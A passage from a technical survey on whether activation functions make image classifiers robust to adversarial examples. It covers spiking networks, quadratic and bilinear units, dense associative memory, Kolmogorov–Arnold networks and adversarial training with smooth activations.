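The network doesn't use the surrogate to classify images, so an attacker can choose any surrogate, and the choice can decide whether the attack succeeds. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven surrogates in otherwise identical white-box attacks and found that the choice greatly affected the success rate, although earlier work had found that it mattered little for training. Researchers have still often attacked a network with the same surrogate they used to train it. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) measured accuracies of 45.01% and 53.61% for two defended networks under FGSM with the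 training surrogate, then found stronger attacks by varying the surrogate's shape and width. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that relying on the training surrogate may give a false sense of security. The 2023 and 2025 papers both attack with several surrogates and count an image as robust only if every attack fails.

This problem also weakens the usual checks for masking. *HIRE-SNN* (2021) tested a spiking defence for the standard warning signs and concluded that obfuscated gradients were not a significant source of its robustness. Accuracy fell as the perturbation budget and the number of attack steps grew, as expected without masking. But an attack that uses a mediocre surrogate gradient can also pass those two checks, because it too gets stronger with more steps and a larger budget.

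A better attack fits the surrogate to the network. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the average change in a unit's output when its potential moves randomly up or down. This is the same idea that broke k-WTA, applied to one unit at a time. If the potentials have standard deviation σ, the result is a bell curve of that width:

exp(−(u − V − b)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).

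The shift b, set to σ/2, corrects for most potentials being below the threshold. The attack succeeded on 100% of ImageNet photographs without access to the training surrogate. On data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness as zeros and ones, a related attack succeeded 82% of the time while changing only 0.24% of the pixels.

The published evidence that spiking networks are inherently robust is now weak. In *MPD-SGR*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attacked a CIFAR-10 spiking network that used an earlier regularisation method. Seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced its accuracy from 92.45% to 0.87%.

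Their defence penalises the share of membrane potentials within γ of the threshold, where the triangular surrogate gradient is nonzero. In their main comparison, the network with this penalty kept 20.55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 8.55% for the best earlier spiking defence. With adversarial training, the figures were 33.38% and 29.52%. These results depend on how the attacker approximates the gradient. In a related experiment, one adversarially trained network with the penalty had 28.94% accuracy when the attack approximated the gradient from individual spikes and 43.12% when it used firing rates.

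Larger weights alone can satisfy this penalty, as they can the saturation penalty of Nayebi and Ganguli. If γ is 1 and the potentials are centred on the threshold with a standard deviation of 1, about 68% of them lie inside the window. Multiplying every distance from the threshold by 10 reduces that share to 8%, although within a single time step each unit still fires for exactly the same inputs. An attack with the old surrogate would find far fewer usable gradients.

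There is some evidence that the networks did more than rescale. On CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points in the network with the penalty and by 48 in the baseline, and rescaling alone would not help against noise. Jiang and colleagues also found that transfer attacks were weaker than white-box ones. They took this as evidence against masking, but k-WTA had passed the same test. A more convincing test would use the bell-shaped surrogate, because its width grows with the spread of the potentials.

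Spiking networks that locate objects in photographs do no better. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked four of them with ten-step PGD. At budgets of 4/255 or 8/255, each lost more than 90% of its mean average precision, a standard score for finding and labelling objects correctly. An ordinary detector lost 96%. Unusually, one spiking detector, EMS-YOLO, still reported more than 70% as many objects as before the attack, although nearly all of them were wrong and its score fell from 0.528 to 0.042.

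A stronger attack with 100 steps left EMS-YOLO with a slightly higher score, 0.056. The attack minimised the detector's total confidence rather than its score, which offers a simpler explanation for the rise than gradient masking, and the stronger version did remove far more detections. Although the rise looks like a warning sign of masking, Kang and Baek argue that the gradients were informative.

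### When rounding removes a perturbation

As with saturation, rounding removes a perturbation only if the attacker cannot reach a threshold within the budget. In the ten-level thermometer code with a budget of 0.031, a pixel of 0.66 can move only between 0.629 and 0.691, so its code cannot change. A pixel of 0.69 can rise to 0.721, cross a threshold and gain another 1 in its code, so rounding hides the slope at that pixel but does not block the perturbation.

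Over a whole image, the effects of these two cases can cancel out. Suppose the brightness values are spread evenly and a unit's ten weights for each pixel imitate a straight line, so that passing one threshold counts as a change of 0.1. An attacker raising the pixels can push about 31% of them over a threshold. The average change per pixel is 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.031, the same as without rounding, because the pixels that cross a threshold make up for those that don't. The total therefore still grows with the number of pixels, as in the linear argument of 2014.

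Changing the number of levels does not help such a unit. With 16 levels, the budget is enough to move a pixel across a threshold from almost any starting value. With five, fewer pixels can cross a threshold, but each jump is twice as large. Rounding reduces the total only if the network puts its large weights on thresholds with few pixels near them. This is easy for MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, but not for photographs. That may also be why thermometer encoding added so little on MNIST, where adversarially trained ReLU networks already learn such thresholds.

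Training could create the gaps inside a network. Penalizing potentials near the threshold could help if the penalty used distance relative to the sum of the unit's absolute weights, as the earlier condition for saturated units does. Gaps are much harder to create with k-WTA because the cut-off is the k-th largest output, which moves with the rest of the layer. In a wide layer, other units' outputs are nearly always close to the cut-off.

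## Do quadratic and higher-order units resist?

A quadratic unit squares a weighted sum, or multiplies two weighted sums together. Its response is curved everywhere and its gradient is rarely zero, so FGSM and PGD can usually use the gradient to construct attacks. Quadratic networks are therefore easier to test fairly than networks of saturating or stepped units, but they are hard to train.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tried models with "quadratic inhibition", a squared term that lowers a unit's output, as distance from the centre does in an RBF unit. Every model with enough inhibition to resist adversarial examples had a high error rate on its own training set. The researchers gave no figures for the models' robustness or training error. A poor fit also makes any robustness less impressive, because no change to an image can alter the output of a network that gives every image the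 same label.

### Squaring can make a unit more sensitive

With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can shift the weighted sum of the earlier unit, which has 784 inputs and weights of size 0.05, by 3.92. If w·x is 3, a linear unit's output rises from 3 to 6.92, while the output of a unit that computes (w·x)² rises from 9 to 47.9, a change of 38.9. The next layer could scale down the squared output, but it would still have grown by a factor of 5.3, compared with 2.3 for the linear output. Even at w·x = 0, where the slope of the square is zero, the same attack raises the squared output by 15.4.

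If a quadratic unit penalises distance from a stored point c, outputting b − ‖x − c‖², an attacker can lower its output a great deal but can never raise it above b. By contrast, the output of (w·x)² grows without limit in both directions along w.

A ceiling on each score does not necessarily bend the decision boundary, though. Suppose a network stores one centre, a, for the 3s and another, b, for the 7s, and picks the closer one. The 3s win when this difference is positive:

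‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖² = 2(a − b)·x + ‖b‖² − ‖a‖².

The squared terms in x cancel, leaving a linear classifier with a flat boundary. The boundary curves only if the network measures distance differently for the two classes or rejects images far from both centres.

### Getting quadratic networks to train

Later work has made quadratic networks trainable, at some cost to their curvature. Fan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Expressivity and Trainability of Quadratic Networks*, studied a unit that computes

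ReLU((u·x + b₁)(v·x + b₂) + s·x² + c),

where x² means the list of squared inputs. Each layer can double the degree of the polynomial that the network computes, so five layers can reach degree 32 and twenty layers about a million. Small differences in the starting weights then cause enormous differences in the output.

Fan and colleagues estimated that, in a network with random weights, each quadratic layer amplifies a small change in an input near zero twice as much as an ordinary layer does. The factor should be nearer √2, because two independent random contributions rarely point in the same direction. Even so, twenty quadratic layers would amplify the change about 1,000 times as much as twenty ordinary ones. This amplification disrupts training, and it also helps an attacker, who wants a small change in the input to have a large effect on the output.

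Their remedy, ReLinear, starts training with v = 0, b₂ = 1, s = 0 and c = 0, so every unit begins as an ordinary ReLU, computing ReLU(u·x + b₁). It then trains the quadratic weights much more slowly than the ordinary ones. In a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, the ordinary weights had an initial learning rate of 0.1. Training was unstable when the quadratic weights had a rate of 0.001 or more. At 0.0001 it was stable, and the network reached an error rate of 7.78%, compared with 8.75% for the same network with ordinary units.

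Other ways of adding higher powers did worse. When Fan and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a 16-layer network with z², the network did not converge at any of the three learning rates they tried. Polynomial networks, which build up higher powers by multiplying weighted sums, did not converge with normal training either. Trained with ReLinear instead, a 20-layer polynomial network had an error rate of 9.80%, higher than the ordinary network's.

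The quadratic network's better accuracy is also partly due to its size, since each quadratic unit has about three times as many parameters as an ordinary one. A 32-layer quadratic network with 1.39 million parameters had an error rate of 6.38%, compared with 6.45% for a widened ordinary network of the same depth with 1.04 million parameters.

These results remove part of the obstacle Goodfellow and colleagues ran into, but ReLinear works by keeping the network close to an ordinary one. The quadratic weights learned a thousand times more slowly than the others. In a separate test on a function of one variable, ReLinear left much smaller high-degree terms than normal training did. Practitioners make a similar compromise when they keep sigmoids near the straight middle of the curve. Fan and colleagues measured accuracy only on unaltered images, so it is unclear whether their networks kept enough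 curvature to affect an attack.

### A task on which linear classifiers must be fragile

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes a simple task on which a quadratic classifier can be robust but no accurate linear classifier can. The paper defines robustness, ρ, as the average straight-line length of the smallest change to an input that flips the label the classifier assigns.

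For a linear classifier w·x + b, the distance from an input to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that the classifier makes no mistakes. Averaging the distance over both classes cancels b and leaves half the difference between the class means, measured along w. That cannot exceed the full length of the difference, so

ρ ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₂‖,

where m₁ and m₂ are the average images of the two classes. If the averages are close together, every perfect linear classifier is fragile, however it was trained. Classifiers that make mistakes get some extra room, in proportion to their error rate.

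In the task, each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and images with vertical lines are slightly brighter. In a 2 × 2 image, for example, let the left-hand pixels be x₁ and x₂ and the right-hand ones x₃ and x₄, from top to bottom. A vertical line on the left gives x₁ = x₂ = 1.05 and x₃ = x₄ = 0.05. A horizontal line at the top gives x₁ = x₃ = 0.95 and x₂ = x₄ = −0.05.

A linear classifier can get every image right by adding up the pixels, since the total is 2.2 for vertical lines and 1.8 for horizontal ones. But lowering each pixel of a vertical image by 0.05, a change of length 0.1, brings the total to the boundary at 2. The average images differ by 0.1 at each pixel, so the theorem's limit is also 0.1, and no perfect linear classifier can be more robust.

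The quadratic classifier that Fawzi and colleagues give for this task simplifies to

(x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃),

which is 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones. Making the whole image brighter or darker changes neither bracket. An attacker has to bring one of the brackets to zero, and the cheapest way is to change two diagonally opposite pixels by 0.5 each. The length of that change is 0.71, seven times the linear limit. In the max norm the gap is even wider, at 0.5 per pixel compared with 0.05.

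The example proves that a quadratic classifier can be robust where linear ones cannot, but training might not find this classifier, because brightness also predicts the class perfectly and a quadratic function can use brightness too.

Fawzi and colleagues also proved a limit for quadratic classifiers of the form xᵀAx. For equally common classes and no mistakes, it is

ρ ≤ 2√(K‖½C₁ − ½C₂‖*).

Each C holds the average product of every pair of pixels in one class. The starred norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches space in different directions. K limits how much the largest positive and negative eigenvalues of A may differ in size. In the 2 × 2 task with K = 1, the limit is 2.19, about three times what the quadratic classifier achieves, so a high limit does not guarantee robustness.

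Fawzi and colleagues then tested support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. They used versions with linear, quadratic, cubic and RBF boundaries, and scaled every image to length 1. The two tasks were telling handwritten 4s from 5s and telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. The table gives the test error in per cent and the measured ρ.

| Boundary | Digits, error | Digits, ρ | Photographs, error | Photographs, ρ |
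|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0 | 0.08 | 21.3 | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0 | 0.19 | 15.3 | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6 | 0.24 | 15.0 | 0.04 |
| RBF, wide | 1.1 | 0.16 | 16.0 | 0.04 |
| RBF, narrow | 0.5 | 0.32 | 13.1 | 0.06 |

On digits, the quadratic boundary more than doubled the change an attacker needed. On photographs, it gave no benefit, even though it made fewer mistakes than the linear one. The digit result may overstate how well curved boundaries resist, because the attack followed gradients to find the smallest successful change, and on a curved boundary such a search can stop at a change that is larger than necessary.

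The theoretical limit does not explain the difference between the two tasks. For quadratic classifiers, the limit was 1.4 on digits and 0.87 on photographs, but the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class was only 0.72 on digits and 0.39 on photographs. A classifier that gets every training image right cannot have a ρ larger than this distance on those images, because changing each image into the nearest one of the other class always flips the label. The limit for quadratic classifiers is above this distance on both tasks, so it rules out nothing more.

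Fawzi and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples arise when a classifier is not flexible enough for its task. This is close to the linear explanation, since linear classifiers are the least flexible in the table. The results on photographs count against both explanations, unless the quadratic and cubic classifiers were still too simple, as Fawzi and colleagues suggested they might be.

### A quadratic network on two spheres

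Quadratic units are most likely to resist adversarial examples on a task that is itself quadratic. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) placed points on two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius R = 1.3. A network had to tell which sphere each point was on. A point's squared distance from the centre determines the answer, so a network with one hidden layer of squaring units can represent a perfect classifier.

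Whatever the weights of such a network, rotating the axes suitably puts its decision rule in the form

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where z is the rotated input. A positive value means the outer sphere. The boundary is an ellipsoid, and the coefficients αᵢ reveal whether the network makes any mistakes at all, with no need for an attack. On the inner sphere the squares zᵢ² add up to 1, so the rule never gives a positive value if every coefficient is at most 1. On the outer sphere they add up to R² = 1.69, so the rule never gives a negative value if every coefficient is at least 1/1.69, or 0.592. The network is perfect exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 1/R² and 1.

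If one coefficient is 1.2, the rule gives 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 for the point on the inner sphere that lies along that axis, so the network wrongly classifies the point as being on the outer sphere.

Testing on random points would almost never reveal this. Suppose half of the 500 coefficients are 1.2 and the other half are 0.4, so all of them are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group, which makes the sum about 0.8, below 1. The network would misclassify fewer than one such point in a trillion. But an attacker can cause an error by moving a point along the sphere until the first group's share rises from a half to three quarters. That takes a move of about 0.26, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

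Gilmer and colleagues trained the quadratic network on 50 million fresh points, and all its coefficients ended up in the correct range. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained the same way, made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. But an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18. The quadratic network was certainly more robust on this task, and the proof does not depend on any attack.

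The advantage disappeared with a smaller training set. With a million training points, the quadratic network again made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but most of its coefficients were out of range. The paper gives the number as 325 out of 500 in its text and 394 in the caption to a histogram of the coefficients.

Gilmer and colleagues also started a network from a perfect solution and kept training it. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. The loss is lower when the network is more confident on typical points. On these points, coefficients that are too high make up for others that are too low, so training does little to keep each one in range.

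They also proved that any classifier with a given error rate on the inner sphere has mistakes close to most points on it, whatever units it uses. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about 0.1. For quadratic networks and both small and large ReLU networks, the average distance was close to the limit for their error rates. Quadratic units therefore helped on this task by making a perfect solution reachable, but a quadratic network that still made errors was about as fragile as an equally accurate ReLU network.

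Error rates limit the robustness of image classifiers less tightly. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes that covered 1% of MNIST digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to a mistake was only 1.3. Better units or training could therefore make MNIST networks more robust without making them more accurate.

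An attacker who cannot see the weights has to learn about the ellipsoid by querying the network. Głuch and Urbanke (2020) argue in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* that the number of queries needed to do half as well as an attacker with full knowledge grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions. This is modest protection, because in 500 dimensions it could mean only a few hundred queries, and the attack described earlier on a classifier hosted by Amazon used 800.

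### Dense associative memory

Dense associative memories use much higher powers. An associative memory stores patterns and, given an incomplete one, recovers the stored pattern that matches best. In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, Krotov and Hopfield (2016) used a dense one as a classifier by treating an image's pixels as the known part of a pattern and its label as the missing part. Each stored memory ξ contributes F(ξ·x), where F is a rectified polynomial, equal to zⁿ for positive z and 0 otherwise.

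A model with power n corresponds to a network with one hidden layer whose activation function has power n − 1, so n = 2 gives a ReLU and n = 3 gives a squared ReLU.

The power n determines how many memories affect a decision. Suppose an image has an overlap ξ·x of 10 with one memory and 8 with another. When n = 2, they contribute 100 and 64, so both affect the decision. When n = 30, the first contributes about 800 times as much as the second, so the best match almost alone determines the decision. As a result, training at low powers produces memories that are features shared by several digits, while at high powers most memories are prototypes, which look like blurred whole digits.

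In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) trained models with powers of 2, 3, 20 and 30 on MNIST. All four had similar error rates on unaltered images, between 1.4% and 1.8%. To attack a model, they moved an image along the gradient towards the model's second choice of digit until it tied with the first, then took one more step.

Krotov and Hopfield made such images from the whole test set and tried them on the other models. The model with power 30 correctly classified 97% of the images made on the models with powers 2 and 3, but images made on the power-30 model fooled the low-power models. They argue that this is not a defect, because those images look like two digits merged together and people would find them ambiguous too.

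The 97% probably overstates the resistance to transfer attacks. The attack stopped changing each image one step beyond the decision boundary of the model used to make it, so the images barely fooled even that model. They were still strong enough to transfer between the two low-power models, but a real attacker would use the whole perturbation budget.

In the white-box test, each model misclassified about 99% of the adversarial images generated against it. This shows that the gradients of the high-power models were usable, so complete gradient masking is unlikely. The rate does not measure robustness, however, because the procedure continued until the label changed. Krotov and Hopfield did not report the size of the changes, which would have been the useful measurement.

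They showed sample images instead. At low powers, an image on the decision boundary looked like the original with faint speckle. At power 30, it looked like a mixture of the original digit and another one. The samples suggest that the power-30 model needed larger changes, but a path that follows the gradient may not be the shortest way to the boundary. Nobody seems to have followed up with a published PGD attack on the power-30 model that uses many steps and a fixed budget.

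If dense associative memories are more robust, their steep activation function is not the whole reason. Krotov and Hopfield replaced the ReLUs in ordinary networks with higher rectified polynomials. They reported, without giving figures, that the altered networks resisted adversarial examples better than ReLU networks but worse than dense associative memories. Dense associative memories also differ from the altered networks in how they compute their outputs and in their training loss.

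The shape of the decision boundary also suggests that curvature is not the source of the resistance. As the power n grows, the memory with the largest overlap increasingly decides the class by itself. The boundary between two classes then approaches the flat surface where two overlaps are equal, ξ₁·x = ξ₂·x. With many memories, the whole boundary becomes nearly piecewise linear, like that of a maxout network. The prototypes probably matter more than curvature. If two memories look like whole digits, the attacker's best direction is the difference between them, which consists of pen strokes rather than speckle.

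More recent theory also attributes the robustness to prototypes. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) analyses a related model and finds that it is much more robust when it stores prototypes than when it stores features. An attack on a prototype model retrieves a stored example, which is meaningful to people. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, warns against generalising from dense associative memory to other networks with high-degree activations.

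### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums, (u·x)(v·x), and has no other activation function. Each output of such a layer is a quadratic function of its input, so it can be written as

λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …,

where the eigenvectors eᵢ are directions at right angles to one another and the eigenvalues λᵢ give their importance. Both come straight from the weights. If this output is the score for the digit 3, an eigenvector with a large positive eigenvalue is a pattern that makes the network see a 3.

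*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) uses these eigenvectors to construct an attack on an MNIST network without running the network. The attack adds a fixed pattern, called a mask, to images. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding the one for 3 might also raise the scores of other digits. To correct for this, the attack computes the mask with a pseudoinverse, a matrix operation that finds a direction affecting the chosen eigenvector but not the others. The mask no longer looks like a 3, but it made the network label more images as 3s and had a stronger effect than random masks.

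Because of the squares, a mask's effect varies from image to image. Suppose the mask adds 1 to e·x. If e·x was 2, its square rises from 4 to 9. If e·x was −0.5, it becomes 0.5 and its square stays at 0.25. A mask that works on every image would have to be large enough to overcome all the negative values of e·x, while an attacker who can see each image would choose the better sign for each one.

The experiment was meant to show how much can be learned from the weights, so it does not settle whether bilinear layers are easier to fool than ReLU layers. But it does show that making a unit quadratic does not necessarily hide its weaknesses. The analysis works because bilinear layers have a structure that *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the same method, describes as "close-to-linear".

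### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) move the curves from the units to the connections. An ordinary connection multiplies its input by a weight. A connection in a KAN applies a learned function φ of one variable, usually a spline, which is a smooth curve that joins several polynomial pieces. The unit then adds up the results:

φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φₙ(xₙ).

Small changes can still add up in such a unit. Each pixel appears in only one term, so an attacker can treat the terms separately, as with a linear unit, and move each pixel to the value within the budget that makes its term largest. The slope of each term takes the place of the linear unit's weight.

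Bending the curves does not necessarily reduce the total. If brightness values are spread evenly, pixels on the steep parts make up for those on the flat parts, as with the staircases of thermometer encoding. The flat parts help only if most of the pixels lie there, as they can on MNIST. A curve that goes up and down is worse than a straight line because its average absolute slope is larger.

Splines are easier to test than staircase functions because their gradients are usable. Standard attacks should therefore measure a KAN's robustness more accurately than they first measured that of thermometer encoding or k-winners-take-all. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) used a mix of attacks that can expose gradient masking: four white-box attacks with up to 40 steps, AutoAttack, transfer attacks, and other black-box methods such as Square Attack.

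*KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) has since proposed a common benchmark for these networks. One defence it describes is training with interval bounds, which calculates the range of outputs that any allowed change to the input could produce and adds a penalty based on that range to the loss. This penalty acts directly on the slopes that let small changes add up. If a KAN did well after this training, at least part of its robustness would come from the penalty, so a fair test of the splines would compare the KAN with a ReLU network trained with the same penalty.

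## Does the activation function matter in adversarial training?

Of the defences described so far, adversarial training has held up best under stronger attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of it, based on FGSM, in the 2014 paper in which they blamed linear units for adversarial examples. Adversarial training uses gradients both to find adversarial examples and to adjust the weights, and the choice of activation can affect both steps. In comparisons published since 2020, the activation usually changed robust accuracy by a few percentage points, and the activations that did best were mostly those that made training easier.

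### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where no entry of δ may be larger than ε in size. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the defender's.

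A linear classifier has an exact formula for the inner maximum. For an image of the positive class with logit z, the worst-case loss is

log(1 + exp(−z + ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|))).

In the earlier MNIST example, the attack lowers the logit from 5 to −4.8 and raises the loss from 0.007 to 4.8. Adversarial training can reduce that loss by raising the original logit z or by shrinking the weights. Pixel i adds wᵢxᵢ to the logit but lets the attacker lower it by up to ε|wᵢ|, so its weight helps on this image only if wᵢxᵢ is larger than ε|wᵢ|. Adversarial training therefore acts directly on the sum of the ε|wᵢ| terms, which is the basis of the linear argument.

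Deep networks have no such formula. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, as Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) note in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. In practice, training runs a few steps of PGD, holds the resulting perturbation fixed, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image.

If the search during training finds only weak adversarial examples, the network learns to resist only those. Gowal and colleagues trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, varying the number of attack steps, and tested it with a strong combination of attacks. Training with one step gave a robust accuracy of 33.5%, two gave 47.8%, ten gave 50.8% and sixteen gave 51.3%. More steps don't help if the gradients used in the search are useless, which is why adversarial training did so little for k-winners-take-all.

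### Smooth curves on ImageNet

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argued that ReLU also gives poor gradients, though in a milder way. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. If a unit's input is −0.01, the gradient gives no hint that a slight increase would switch the unit on. They compared ReLU with Parametric Softplus,

f(x) = (1/α) log(1 + e^(αx)),

whose slope is 1/(1 + e^(−αx)). With α = 10, the slope is 0.475 at −0.01 and 0.525 at 0.01, so it barely changes where ReLU's slope jumps. Farther out the two nearly agree. At −0.5 and 0.5, the Softplus slopes are 0.007 and 0.993.

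The experiments used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. To save time, training used PGD with a single step from a random starting point, while the final test used PGD with 200 steps. The perturbation budget was 4/255.

In one set of experiments, Xie and colleagues computed the network's output with ReLU but used the slope of Softplus to compute gradients. They could make this substitution for the attack, the weight updates, or both. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

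| Where training used the Softplus slope | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| In the attack | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| In the weight updates | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| In both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

All four trained networks use ReLU and have the same structure, so the 3.9-point difference between the first and last rows comes from their weights, which differ because training used different gradients. A smoother activation function in the finished network cannot explain the difference.

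Replacing ReLU altogether helped more. Accuracy under PGD reached 38.7% with Parametric Softplus and 42.3%, the best result, with SiLU, which computes x/(1 + e^(−x)) and looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner and a slight dip below zero. The SiLU network classified 69.7% of unaltered images correctly, so the extra robustness did not reduce accuracy on those images.

### Why better gradients are a plausible cause

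The training loss supports this explanation. Using the Softplus slope for the weight updates lowered the loss from 2.71 to 2.59, so the network fitted its training images better. Training the ReLU network for twice as long lowered the loss to 2.62, but robust accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Adding a second attack step during training raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, less than the smoother slope did.

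Xie and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a kink to a smooth activation function, ELU, which computes x for positive inputs and α(eˣ − 1) for negative ones. Its slope is α just below zero and 1 just above, so it is smooth only when α is 1. Robust accuracy was 41.1% at α = 1 and fell to 33.2% at α = 2, about the same as with ReLU. The variant CELU, which uses α(e^(x/α) − 1) for negative inputs, is smooth at every α, and its robust accuracy fell by only 0.5 points over the same range.

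Another possible cause is that most of these curves respond to negative inputs, while ReLU does not. To test this, Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input and rises smoothly from zero for positive ones. It reached 40.3%, so most of the gain does not require a response to negative inputs.

Better gradients explain only part of SiLU's advantage over ReLU. Changing only the gradients accounted for 3.9 of the 9.3 points between them. SiLU also did 3.6 points better than Parametric Softplus, although both are smooth, and the experiments do not isolate the reason.

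Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the gain. The SiLU network's accuracy fell as the attack took more steps, from 48.7% with 5 steps to 42.7% with 50 and 42.3% with 200. If poor gradients hindered the attack on the ReLU network, they would make it look more robust than it is. There is slight evidence of this, since using the Softplus slope in a one-step attack on an adversarially trained ReLU network lowered its accuracy from 48.7% to 48.0%. But these checks all relied on PGD, and a gradient-free attack on the ImageNet networks would have made the case stronger.

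### Smaller and less consistent effects on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues got mixed results when they repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, again training with one-step PGD but testing with AutoAttack. Softplus improved robust accuracy by 2.3 points over ReLU, and GELU, another rounded version of ReLU, improved it by 0.7. SiLU, which had been the best activation on ImageNet, did clearly worse than ReLU, as did ELU. Their training errors were also higher than ReLU's, by 4.1 points for SiLU and 10.6 for ELU.

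Gowal and colleagues ran a more careful comparison on CIFAR-10, with ten attack steps in training. Their tests combined two versions of PGD from AutoAttack with another strong attack, MultiTargeted. They trained each network both on CIFAR-10 alone and on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 photographs from the internet, which a separate classifier had labelled. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at a budget of 8/255.

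| Activation | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 51.40 | 59.54 |
| Leaky ReLU | 51.00 | 58.55 |
| ReLU | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| GELU | 50.66 | 59.37 |
| Softplus | 50.61 | 57.83 |
| ELU | 49.20 | 56.48 |

SiLU did best in both columns, but it led ReLU by only 0.6 points without the extra images and 1.1 points with them. (The paper's main text gives the first gain as 0.8, which doesn't match.) The ReLU results varied by about a quarter of a point over ten training runs. For each of the other activations, the experimenters trained two networks and kept the better one on a validation set, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

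Smoothness did not predict which activation functions did best. Softplus and ELU are smooth but did worse than ReLU, while leaky ReLU, which has a kink at zero and a gentle slope for negative inputs, did slightly better than ReLU. Gowal and colleagues concluded that ReLU remained a good choice.

### Curvature and overfitting

The results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 may differ partly because the networks had different problems. On ImageNet, the ReLU network had trouble fitting the training images, so easier optimisation could help a lot. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks often show robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images after a certain point but falls on test images. Stopping training early limits this fall.

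Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, studied how the activation affects overfitting. They measured the curvature of a smooth activation by its largest second derivative, which is 0.5 for SiLU, 0.8 for GELU and 2 for LiSHT (x · tanh(x)). They trained 18-layer networks for 200 epochs and tested them with 20-step PGD from five starting points. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column is for the checkpoint that did best on a validation set, which is the one early stopping would select.

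| Activation | Training images, final | Test images, final | Test images, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.27 | 47.21 | 50.31 |
| ReLU | 82.46 | 49.25 | 51.06 |
| GELU | 65.45 | 49.31 | 50.15 |
| SiLU | 56.15 | 48.91 | 49.41 |

The gap between training and test images shrank from 33 points with ReLU to 7 with SiLU, almost entirely because SiLU did worse on the training images. SiLU did not do better on the test images, and ReLU with early stopping beat it by 1.65 points.

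Low curvature helped more on CIFAR-100, where the SiLU network ended training with 24.3% robust accuracy and the ReLU network with 18.8%. Early stopping again removed the advantage, bringing ReLU to 25.9% and SiLU to 25.8%. In practice, a low-curvature activation helps mainly by letting training run to the end without losing much robustness.

The same effect appeared with activation functions that aren't smooth. Singla and colleagues varied the slope k of a leaky ReLU for negative inputs and used |1 − k|, the size of the kink, as a stand-in for curvature. The gap in robust accuracy between training and test images was 33 points with k = 0, an ordinary ReLU, and 4 points with k = 0.5. Final robust accuracy on the test images fell from 49.5% to 48.7%. A leaky ReLU with k = 0.5 is closer to a straight line than ReLU is, so making the unit more linear reduced robustness only slightly here.

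Singla and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to prefer low curvature. Suppose the network's output is −1 at an image, the class changes at 0, and the output rises with slope 2 in some direction. If the output rises in a straight line, the boundary is 0.5 away. If it curves upwards with a second derivative of 4, the boundary is only 0.37 away. In a two-layer network, the second derivative of the output depends directly on that of the activation. This argument assumes everything else stays fixed, but training also changes the weights and slopes.

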